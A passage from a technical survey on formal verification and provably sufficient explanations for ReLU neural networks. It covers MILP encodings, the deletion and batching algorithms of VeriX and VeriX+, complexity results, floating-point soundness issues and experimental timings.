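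With S = {x2}, the constraints are x2 = 0.2 and 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7. Now x1 + x2 lies in [0.2, 0.9], but x1 − x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.5], so h2 needs a binary variable:

- h1 = x1 + 0.2
- h2 ≥ x1 − 0.2
- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≤ (x1 − 0.2) + 0.2·(1 − a)
- h2 ≤ 0.5·a
- h1 − h2 ≥ h1 + h2

The last line again requires h2 ≤ 0. With a = 0, every x1 from 0 to 0.2 satisfies all six lines. The solver might return x1 = 0.1, where h1 = 0.3, h2 = 0 and both scores are 0.3. This tie is a counterexample, so {x2} is not sufficient.

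This result depends on counting ties as failures, since every counterexample in this network is a tie. Counting them this way also makes the check easier to encode, because linear solvers accept ≥ but not >. The prediction is A > B, so its negation is B ≥ A, which the solver accepts unchanged. If ties went to A, the negation would be B > A. The user would have to replace it with something like B ≥ A + 0.0001, and the search would miss any counterexample where B leads by less than that margin.

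The solver can instead maximise B − A. With x1 fixed at 0.7, the maximum is −0.4, reached at x2 = 0.5. With x2 fixed at 0.2, the maximum is 0. Under the strict rule, a negative maximum proves sufficiency, so the solver can stop as soon as its upper bound on the maximum falls below zero. How far the maximum is below zero also shows how much numerical error the proof could tolerate.

### The experiments of 2019

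Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples each. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 92%. They used CPLEX as the MILP solver and Yices2 as the SMT solver, the best of the four SMT solvers they tried. The time limit for explaining every sample in a dataset was 1,800 seconds on a laptop. To compute an explanation, the method tries to free each feature in turn, with one solver call per feature.

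| Dataset | Features | Average explanation size | SMT, average time | MILP, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.04 s | 0.13 s |
| australian | 14 | 8.8 | 1.38 s | 0.33 s |
| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 3.32 s | 0.32 s |
| auto | 25 | 20.0 | 2.69 s | 0.36 s |
| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 5.08 s | 0.85 s |

CPLEX, the MILP solver, was faster on average for most of the datasets. The paper describes it as consistently faster, but Yices2 was quicker on voting and slightly quicker on one other dataset. The worst cases differ more. The slowest explanation on cleve took Yices2 61 seconds and CPLEX 0.6 seconds. Part of the difference may arise because Yices2 computes with exact fractions and CPLEX with rounded numbers.

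The average explanation kept between 28.5% and 86.7% of the features across datasets, with a mean of 60.5%. In the australian dataset, some samples needed only one of the 14 features, while others needed all of them. Searching for the smallest possible explanation lowered the mean to 52.6%, but that search ran out of time on three datasets.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compare their explanations for one voting record with those of Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who used a Bayesian network classifier. The explanations for the Bayesian network needed nine votes, while those for four newly trained neural networks needed only three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues call this impressive and suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the explanations are for different classifiers, so the comparison shows little about the methods that produced them.

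MNIST was much harder, even though the networks had only 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX needed 53 seconds per explanation on average, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 checks. No SMT solver finished a single explanation within an hour. The explanations kept 64% of the pixels on average, which makes them hard to interpret as reasons for the predictions.

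The paper acknowledges that faster tools for neural networks already existed, but it uses general-purpose solvers because the loop has to add and remove constraints between calls without rebuilding the problem. The paper calls its program a proof of concept, and the main result is that exact explanations of small networks are possible.

### How hard a single check can be

Katz and colleagues introduced an SMT solver with built-in support for ReLUs in *Reluplex* (2017) and stated that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Verification is treated here as a yes-or-no problem, where "yes" means that a counterexample exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time). The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time in every case.

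Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The first half must show that a "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as that short proof, without showing that its real-valued coordinates can always be written briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Given this list, every ReLU becomes a linear equation, and a linear program can quickly check whether a matching input exists.

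The other half shows that a verifier could solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The network has one input per variable and computes how many clauses of the formula are true. This works if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts 0.37. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to exclude such values, and Sälzer and Lange showed that it let every value between 0 and 1 through. Their replacement computes

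max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also proved that the problem stays NP-complete with a single hidden layer and one output. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks that contain only ReLUs, as well as membership in NP for any piecewise linear activation.

The result means that some networks are hard to check, but a given network may not be. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k lists to try, so a check with few unstable neurons is always manageable. The example network needs at most two linear programs. The MNIST network with 121 unstable neurons has up to 2^121, or about 10^36, lists to try, yet the solver of Tjeng and colleagues settled more than 95% of the images without branching.

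Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested mathematically whether the hard cases become easy when random noise is added to every weight and bias. They might if they depended on finely tuned weights that training would never produce. The construction turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose output is above or below a threshold by at least m/60. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but at a standard deviation of 1/2048 it is almost always smaller than that gap, so it almost never changes the answer. So if randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems quickly, as is usually assumed, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian notes that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

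*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time scales with input dimension. In a sufficiency check the fixed features drop out, so the relevant dimension is the number of freed features. This is a problem for images, where a useful explanation has to free hundreds of pixels.

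### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The encoding treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network and the solver mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits.

By default, CPLEX and Gurobi (the solver Tjeng and colleagues used) accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to 0.000001. Suppose the observed x1 in the example network were 0.5000001. Then {x1} would be sufficient, because x2 never exceeds 0.5. But at x2 = 0.5, the inequality B ≥ A fails by 0.0000002, which is within this tolerance, so the solver may return this point as a counterexample.

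The solvers also accept a binary variable as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of one. In the constraint y ≤ u·a, with u = 1,000 and a = 0.00001, an "inactive" neuron can still output up to 0.01. Tight bounds also reduce this error, because they make u smaller.

Such errors produce false counterexamples, which the user can catch by running the network on the reported point. A false "unsatisfiable" is worse, because it comes with no point to test. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues) exploits rounding errors to mislead the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

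A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network it checks rounds its calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier bounds how fast the gap between two scores can change and certifies an input if the gap is too large to close within distance ε. Any false certificate must therefore come from the network's rounding. Murray found such certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but in normal 32-bit arithmetic they appeared only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search through ordinary test images found none at the distances people use in practice.

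Rounding is a minor concern for a normally trained network, but a real one for a network from an untrusted source, which someone may have tampered with. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Using the same manipulation on CIFAR-10, Murray refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

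Murray accounts for rounding error by calculating how far it can push the scores from their exact values and requiring a correspondingly larger gap between them. This eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not.

The certificates let all features move within a small distance, so they cover only the empty set of fixed features. But the same idea would work for a MILP check. Replacing B ≥ A with B ≥ A − δ makes the solver search for near-ties as well as counterexamples. If it finds neither, the proof holds as long as the combined error in the score gap is smaller than δ. With x1 fixed at 0.7, the example network would pass for every δ below 0.4.

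In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the rounding itself for networks that run on integer-only processors, where the rounding follows simple rules. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot propose constraint programming over continuous variables, a technique that can round its intervals outwards so that they always contain the exact value.

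The most literal approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 verification tasks of this kind. ESBMC, in its basic configuration, gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo reported 10 faulty programs as correct, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

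## Minimal explanations and the order of testing

A solver can check any one set of features, but n features form 2^n sets, and many of the sufficient ones are useless as explanations. The set of all features is always sufficient, for example, and it explains nothing. Researchers therefore ask for one of two stronger properties:

- A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Every abductive explanation has this property by definition.
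- A sufficient set is smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Papers also call such a set "cardinality-minimal" or "minimum".

Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. The example network has too few features to show this, but a classifier with three features can. At the observed input, its predicted class leads by 4.5 points. Freeing x1 can reduce the lead by up to 3 points, and freeing x2 or x3 can reduce it by up to 2 points each. These reductions add up, and the prediction holds as long as their total stays below 4.5.

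- Freeing x2 and x3 costs at most 4 points, so {x1} is sufficient.
- Freeing x1 costs at most 3 points, so {x2, x3} is sufficient. Freeing x2 or x3 as well would raise the possible loss to 5, so both have to stay.

Both sets are subset-minimal, but only {x1} is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small classifier that has the same two explanations.

### The deletion algorithm

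The standard method starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time:

1. Let S contain all the features.
2. Take the next feature i in the traversal order and check whether S without i is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove i from S permanently. Otherwise keep i.
4. Stop after the last feature and return S.

Testing the features one at a time takes one check per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. Ignatiev and colleagues used this method with general-purpose solvers. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) combines it with the neural network verifier Marabou and lets the freed pixels vary only within a distance ε of their original values.

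The result is always sufficient, because the algorithm removes a feature only after a successful check. It is also subset-minimal. Let S* be the final set and i any feature in it. When the algorithm tested i, the current set S still contained all of S*, and S without i was insufficient. S* without i is a subset of S without i, so by the first monotonicity fact it is insufficient too. Every proper subset of S* lacks at least one feature of S*, so the same argument rules it out. The algorithm therefore never needs to retest a feature it kept, and a single pass is enough.

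Wu, Wu and Barrett prove sufficiency and minimality as separate theorems. Sufficiency requires only a sound verifier, but minimality also requires a complete one, because the algorithm keeps a feature whenever the verifier returns "unknown", even if the explanation doesn't need it.

Each failed check also produces a counterexample, an input that differs from the original only in feature i and the features freed so far but gets a different prediction. VeriX returns these counterexamples with the explanation, one for each feature in it.

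### Why separate tests cannot be combined

Running 784 checks one after another is slow, but testing every feature in parallel and freeing all those that pass can give a wrong result, because features that can be freed individually cannot always be freed together. In the example network at ε = 0.3, x1 can fall to 0.4 and x2 can rise to 0.5. Class A still wins if only one of them moves, but if both do, the classes can tie. The deletion algorithm avoids this because the features it has already freed stay free while it tests the next one. It frees whichever feature it tests first, so it returns {x2} if it starts with x1 and {x1} if it starts with x2.

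Failed tests, however, can be combined. If freeing feature i alone can change the prediction, then every set without i is insufficient, so i belongs to every explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues note that a program can therefore look for necessary features in parallel, but it needs a proof about the joint effect of several features before it frees them together.

### Choosing the traversal order

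In the three-feature classifier, testing x1 first gives the explanation {x2, x3}, because freeing x1 uses up most of the 4.5 points, while testing it last gives {x1}. A good order starts with the features that matter least. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the explanation is supposed to reveal which features matter. In practice, researchers order the features using a quick estimate of each one's influence. A poor estimate makes the explanation larger, but the explanation is still valid.

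VeriX changes one pixel at a time, either to zero or to its opposite (black to white, for instance), and measures how far the network's confidence in the predicted class falls, which requires only ordinary runs of the network. It then tests the pixels from least to most sensitive. Wu, Wu and Barrett compared this order with 100 random orders on each of ten MNIST images, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation. On average, explanations on MNIST contained 181 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294 with a random order. The difference was much smaller on GTSRB traffic signs, with 357 pixels against 384.

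A weakness of this estimate is that it ignores ε. Turning a white pixel black may have a large effect even if a change of 1% has almost none. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor called VeriX+ that takes ε into account. It lets each feature vary alone within ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score, using interval arithmetic or a tighter method called CROWN. It tests the features with the highest lower bounds first.

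In the example network at ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on A's score of 0.8 when x1 varies and 1.1 when x2 varies. VeriX+ would therefore test x2 first and return {x1}. This ranking considers only A's score, but raising x2 threatens the prediction by raising B's score. Varying either feature alone can cut A's lead from 1.0 to 0.4, so the two features would tie if ranked by the lead. FaVeX, the method from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, ranks features by a bound on that lead.

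### Testing features in batches

If the order puts the unimportant features first, there should be long runs of features that can all be freed. VeriX+ looks for these runs with a form of binary search. It splits the features into two halves, keeping their order, and uses a single check to test whether the whole first half can vary at once. If so, it frees that half and moves on to the second. If not, it splits the first half and repeats the procedure on the parts before turning to the second half.

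With a complete verifier, testing features in batches gives the same explanation as testing them one at a time. If a batch can vary, then by monotonicity each of its features would have passed its own test in turn. If the batch fails, the algorithm keeps splitting it until it finds the features responsible.

Wu, Li and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, which Junker published in 2004 for over-constrained problems. It differs in that, when the first half fails, it immediately checks the second half and, if that half can vary, frees it before returning to the first. Features can therefore leave the explanation out of order, so the result may differ from that of the deletion algorithm.

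The number of checks depends on how many features have to stay. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the extreme cases are:

| Method | Every pixel can be freed | No pixel can be freed |
|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 784 | 784 |
| binary search | 2 | 1,295 |
| QuickXplain | 10 | 1,566 |

When a check on a batch of features fails, the algorithm still has to test the parts of the batch, so the failed check only adds to the total. Binary search therefore needs about one and a half checks per feature in the worst case, and QuickXplain needs nearly two.

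An earlier method, the dichotomic search of Izza and colleagues, needs more checks. It looks for the first feature in the order that cannot be freed, then starts again from the beginning to find the next one. Each search over 784 pixels takes about ten checks, so an explanation with 180 pixels would need about 1,800. Wu, Li and colleagues note that Izza and colleagues themselves reported that this method always needed more checks than there were features. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes a parallel version, in which several processors test different points in the order at the same time and the search then continues in the chunk that contains the feature. This shortens the waiting time but does not make the individual checks easier.

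Testing pixels in batches usually saves time overall. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that, with the same verifier and the same small networks, binary search cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds on MNIST, where the explanations averaged 71 pixels. On GTSRB, where they averaged 352, the time fell only from 518 to 345 seconds.

Testing features in batches helps mostly early in the order. Once the search has narrowed a batch down to one feature and failed to free it, most of the remaining features are important and further batches tend to fail. FaVeX therefore switches to testing features one at a time. It also gives batch checks only a tenth of the normal time limit, to reduce the time spent on batches that fail.

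### Experiments with VeriX and VeriX+

Wu, Li and colleagues compared the two systems on the first 100 test images of three datasets, leaving out images for which the empty set was sufficient. The distance ε was 5% of the brightness range on MNIST and 1% on the other two. The VeriX+ figures below are for the bound-based order with binary search.

| Network | Pixels in image | VeriX, size | VeriX, time | VeriX+, size | VeriX+, time |
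|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 187 | 92 s | 180 | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 | 615 s | 334 | 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 | 438 s | 466 | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 1,617 s | 554 | 371 s |

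The new order makes the explanations smaller, since binary search alone does not change the result. It removed more than a third of the pixels from the explanations on GTSRB but only about 4% on MNIST. Wu, Li and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

Most of the time VeriX+ saves comes from binary search, but some comes from the simpler step of checking the nine rival classes from highest score to lowest. A counterexample usually belongs to one of the highest-scoring classes, and the check ends as soon as one is found. This ordering alone reduced the time for the convolutional GTSRB network from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

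QuickXplain was worthwhile only when the testing order was poor. It reduced the explanations for the convolutional GTSRB network from 569 to 506 pixels with the older sensitivity order. With the bound-based order, it saved less than one pixel on average for every network and took 13% to 33% longer than binary search.

All of these networks are tiny by modern standards. Each has only 20 ReLUs, because the convolutional layers have no activation function. Their accuracies on GTSRB are 86% and 90%. The experiments show that good ordering and batching help, but they provide little evidence of how either would work on a network with thousands of unstable neurons.

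Wu, Wu and Barrett also tried VeriX on networks with 50,960 and 106,416 ReLUs, using an incomplete verifier. An explanation took about half an hour for the MNIST network and almost two and a half hours for the GTSRB network. These explanations are sufficient, but some of their features may be superfluous. On the small MNIST network, where both kinds of verifier could run, using the incomplete verifier instead of the complete one increased the average explanation from 181 to 331 pixels. On GTSRB, with a much smaller ε of 0.5%, the average increased only from 357 to 385 pixels.

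### Searching for a smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm finds one subset-minimal set, but one pass is not enough to determine whether a smaller one exists. The usual way to check is to use contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they are freed and all other features keep their observed values. The three-feature classifier has two, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, each with a possible loss of 5 points. Freeing x2 and x3 can cause a loss of only 4 points, which is too small to change the prediction.

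A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If S contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free and can change the prediction. Conversely, if S is insufficient, the features outside S can change the prediction, so they include a contrastive explanation that has no features in S.

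A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the three-feature example, the minimal hitting sets of {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are {x1} and {x2, x3}, as expected. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that this duality also holds for distance-restricted explanations. In the example network at ε = 0.3, the only contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}, so the abductive explanations are its minimal hitting sets, {x1} and {x2}.

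A program can use the duality without listing every contrastive explanation in advance:

1. Find a smallest set H that hits every contrastive explanation found so far. At the start there are none, so H is empty.
2. Check whether H is sufficient. If it is, return it.
3. Otherwise, shrink the set of freed features to a contrastive explanation, add it to the collection and go back to step 1.

For the three-feature classifier, the empty set fails, and the program might find the contrastive explanation {x1, x2}. It could then try {x2}, which fails because freeing x1 and x3 can lower the score by 5 points, so it adds {x1, x3} to the collection. Only x1 is in both sets, and {x1} passes the check. It is the smallest sufficient set because every sufficient set must hit both contrastive explanations, and the empty set hits neither.

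The collection can grow exponentially, and each round requires a new optimisation and new verifier calls. Even on the small tabular networks of Ignatiev and colleagues, the search for smallest sets did not always finish in time. Wu, Wu and Barrett consider that hitting-set methods require too much computation for large networks and images, and rely on a good traversal order instead.

#### Why the problem is harder than a single check

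A single check determines whether all inputs that match the original on a given set of features keep the same prediction. Finding a smallest set involves deciding whether some set of at most k features passes this check. Adding "some set" before "all inputs" raises the problem from the level of NP to Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Barceló and colleagues proved this in 2020 for networks with binary inputs, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended it to continuous inputs. In their proof, a guess at which ReLUs are active replaces the guess at input values that works for binary inputs.

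Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that approximating the size of the smallest set within a factor of n^(1/2 − δ) is also Σ₂ᴾ-hard, for any δ above zero. For 784 features, the square root of n is 28. The theorem describes how the worst-case difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't rule out much better results on a particular image.

### Neural additive models

The problem becomes much easier when the network has a suitable structure. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

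f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the model predicts class 1 when the total is at least zero. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest explanation for such a model with few checks.

Suppose the model predicts class 1. A feature's drop is the most that freeing it can lower the total. Drops add up because no feature affects another's contribution. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first, for as long as the total stays at or above zero, therefore frees as many features as possible. If a sufficient set fixes a feature with a small drop and leaves one with a larger drop free, swapping the two keeps the set sufficient.

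The decision rule of the example network also has this additive form, since the network predicts A exactly when x1 − x2 is positive. At (0.7, 0.2) the difference is 0.5. Over the full ranges, changing x1 can lower it by up to 0.7 and changing x2 by up to 0.3, so only x2 can be freed, and the explanation is again {x1}.

The method needs only the order of the drops, so it avoids computing them exactly, which would be slow because each fᵢ is still a neural network. For each feature, a verifier repeatedly checks whether fᵢ always stays above a value m, and each check halves the interval in which the minimum of fᵢ must lie. The search stops when the intervals for different features no longer overlap. These checks involve networks with a single input and can run in parallel. Their number grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so two features with nearly equal drops take longer to separate.

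The second stage uses binary search to find the smallest k for which fixing the k features with the largest drops is sufficient. This takes about log₂ n checks on the whole model, or about five for a model with 30 features. The sorting is essential. If the search freed the features of the three-feature classifier in the order x2, x1, x3, it would stop after x2 and return {x1, x3}, although x3 is superfluous.

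Bassan and colleagues compared the method with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets. They ran the deletion algorithm with the features in their listed order and again in order of sensitivity.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
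| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The method was much faster on two datasets, but on FICO HELOC, a set of credit applications, it was slower than both versions of the deletion algorithm. The paper nonetheless reports substantial runtime gains in general. The comparison also measures how far subset-minimal sets are from the smallest, which is rarely done. With the sensitivity order, the deletion algorithm was almost optimal on Credit but returned four times as many features as necessary on Breast Cancer. A reasonable order can therefore still produce a much larger set than necessary, and without the additive structure the user would have no practical way to notice.

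Additive models are popular partly because people can plot each fᵢ and read it directly. To test whether these models still need formal checks, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The method then took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC.

These results apply only to additive models, which cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as income mattering only for applicants without a job. They therefore don't carry over to ordinary image classifiers, where the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

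### Is a smaller explanation better?

Most papers on the subject assume that smaller explanations are better. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues call the preference for small sets "a common view in the literature" and cite earlier papers that share it, rather than evidence from users. No such evidence is needed to prefer a subset-minimal set to a larger set that contains it, because removing an unnecessary feature from a sufficient set makes the guarantee cover more inputs. But this argument applies only when one set contains the other, so it gives no reason to prefer a set of three features to a set of four that doesn't include them.

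Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest, following an anonymous reviewer, that an explanation's size can serve as a rough proxy for how trustworthy it is. They suggest this because the sensitivity order gave explanations that were both smaller and, in their judgment, more sensible than those from random orders. They did not test this with users, and Wu, Li and colleagues leave the question of how useful explanations are to humans for future work.

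The size of an explanation can help identify wrong predictions. For a fully connected MNIST network, Wu, Li and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence recognised wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, where guessing would give 50%. Size also separated MNIST digits from unrelated images better than confidence did. This is plausible because a large explanation leaves few pixels that can vary together without possibly changing the prediction. However, a user who relies on this signal needs only the number of pixels and doesn't have to look at the explanation itself.

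The explanations are hard to read because they contain so many pixels. The smallest average size in the VeriX+ experiments is 101 pixels, and the smallest average for traffic signs is over 300. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes an MNIST explanation for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs as "too large to be meaningful".

Explanations can also include pixels that people would not expect. For a handwritten "2", VeriX returned parts of the white stroke and some black background pixels, because the digit might become a "0" or a "3" if those background pixels turned white. Including them is correct and informative, but a person has to work out which other class each one excludes. The counterexamples that VeriX returns can help, since each is an image that the network classifies differently.

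For images, the arrangement of the pixels may matter more than their number. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network to select the part of an image that preserves a classifier's prediction, without a formal guarantee. Penalising only the number of selected pixels often left isolated specks, which they considered less interpretable, so they added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels to get connected regions. They did not base this judgement on a user study, but it suggests that a slightly larger connected patch can be easier to understand than the smallest possible set.

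#### Several explanations for one prediction

A single explanation can also mislead because it is only one of many. At ε = 0.3, the example network has the explanations {x1} and {x2}. Someone who sees only {x1} might conclude that x2 is irrelevant, although {x2} is an equally good explanation. For an image, the number of minimal explanations can be enormous, and the traversal order determines which one the user sees.

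The hitting-set duality makes it possible in principle to list all minimal explanations by continuing the search after the first one, but the list can be exponentially long. A simpler option is to report only the features that belong to every explanation. Finding them takes one check per feature, with all the other features fixed, and the checks can run in parallel. In the example network, x1 belongs to every explanation over the full ranges, while at ε = 0.3 neither feature does.

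Users could also rank explanations by something other than size. La Malfa and colleagues let the user assign a penalty to each word and search for the sufficient set with the lowest total penalty. A bank could use the same idea to prefer explanations based on features that an applicant can change, such as income, over those based on age.

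## Faster checks with bounds and reduced networks

The deletion algorithm needs one sufficiency check per feature, and an exact solver can take exponential time on each. But many of these checks are easy. If a pixel in the corner of an image barely affects the scores, a rough bound on how much the scores can change is enough to prove that the pixel can vary.

This kind of estimate computes a range for each class that is guaranteed to contain every value the class's score can take. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above all the others, the set of fixed features is sufficient. If it overlaps another range, the check is inconclusive, because the set may be insufficient or the ranges may just be too wide, and bounds alone cannot produce a counterexample to show that the set is insufficient.

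Because bounds provide a sound but incomplete check, the resulting explanation is always sufficient but may not be minimal. When a bound fails, Gomes and colleagues call an exact solver, Bassan and colleagues repeat the check on a more detailed version of the network, and Boumazouza and colleagues keep the feature and leave exact verification as an optional last step.

### Interval bounds before the solver

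Gomes and colleagues run interval arithmetic before each solver call. They enter every fixed feature as a single value and every other feature as its whole range. In the example network, testing x2 first means fixing x1 at 0.7 and letting x2 range over [0.2, 0.5]:

- h1 lies in [0.9, 1.2] and h2 in [0.2, 0.5].
- A = h1 + h2 lies in [1.1, 1.7].
- B = h1 − h2 lies in [0.4, 1.0].

The lowest possible A is above the highest possible B, so x2 can vary and the program doesn't need the solver.

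Testing x1 first means fixing x2 at 0.2 and letting x1 range over [0, 0.7]. Then h1 lies in [0.2, 0.9] and h2 in [0, 0.5], which puts A in [0.2, 1.4] and B in [−0.3, 0.9]. (The paper gives the upper ends as 1.0 and 0.5, apparently by mistake, but the intervals overlap either way.) Because the intervals overlap, the check is inconclusive, so the solver runs and finds a tie, for instance at x1 = 0.1. The paper attributes the overlap to intervals that are wider than the true ranges, but no sound bound could have succeeded here, because x1 is necessary.

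The width of the intervals does matter if the observed x1 is 0.6 instead of 0.7. With x1 fixed at 0.6, A still wins for every x2 up to 0.5, so {x1} is sufficient. But interval arithmetic gives at least 0.9 for A and at most 1.0 for B, which doesn't prove that A wins. The lower bound for A uses h1 = 0.8 and the upper bound for B uses h1 = 1.1, but h1 can't have both values at once. These intervals prove that {x1} is sufficient only when x1 is above 0.65, while the true threshold is 0.5.

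An inconclusive check still helps the solver, because its intervals can improve on the tight bounds computed after training. For each neuron, Gomes and colleagues keep the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. When x1 is free, for example, the lower bound on x1 − x2 rises from −0.5 to −0.2. For B, they keep the older lower bound of 0.2 because the new one is only −0.3. If the new bounds settle the sign of a neuron's sum, the solver no longer needs a binary variable for that neuron. The program discards the new bounds before testing the next feature, because they hold only for one set of fixed features.

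This removed between 32% and 68% of the binary variables, depending on the network, whereas bounds over the whole input domain had removed at most 23%. The paper's table shows a reduction of less than half on three networks, although the paper describes it as more than half on every network.

Gomes and colleagues tested 14 small networks on five datasets and compared the method with the solver-only approach of Ignatiev and colleagues. Both methods return the same explanations, so only the running time differs. Each time in the table is the total for all inputs explained.

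| Network | Inputs explained | Solver only | Bounds first | Of which solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 3 layers of 3 neurons | 15 | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | 0.05 s |
| Sonar, 6 layers of 8 | 21 | 17 s | 32 s | 0.07 s |
| Sonar, 8 layers of 12 | 21 | 161 s | 59 s | 0.07 s |
| Digits, 3 layers of 8 | 180 | 187 s | 189 s | 0.58 s |
| Digits, 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s | 0.58 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s | 0.13 s |
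| MNIST, 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s | 0.13 s |

The best result was on Digits, where the time fell 89%, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. However, the method was slower on 8 of the 14 networks, which the paper describes as "a few cases". The method saves time when the solver is slow, and solver time grows quickly with network size.

On the largest MNIST network, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, but the total time was still 2,513 seconds. Twenty images with 784 pixels each require 15,680 tests, so each test took about 0.16 seconds outside the solver. Interval arithmetic through a few dozen neurons should take far less than that. Most of the time probably goes into updating the solver's constraints, and better code might remove much of it.

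The figure of 0.13 seconds seems too low for twenty MNIST images, although the paper doesn't report the number of solver calls. Intervals can't show that a pixel is necessary, so the solver still has to find a counterexample for every pixel that stays in an explanation. The total times are better evidence of how much time the method saves.

### Merging neurons

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues speed up the check by shrinking the network. They use a construction by Ladner and Althoff that removes a group of neurons from a layer and replaces each one's output with an interval that contains it. The construction multiplies these intervals by the old weights and adds the results to the next layer's biases, so the biases become intervals too. The reduced network then produces an interval for each class instead of a single score.

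The paper calls this merging. It loses the least precision with neurons whose outputs hardly vary over the domain, because a narrow interval can replace each of them. Such neurons are common in networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that flattens out near 0 and 1. Many sigmoid neurons output values close to 1 for every allowed input. The reduction rate ρ is the share of neurons that remain, so ρ = 100% is the original network.

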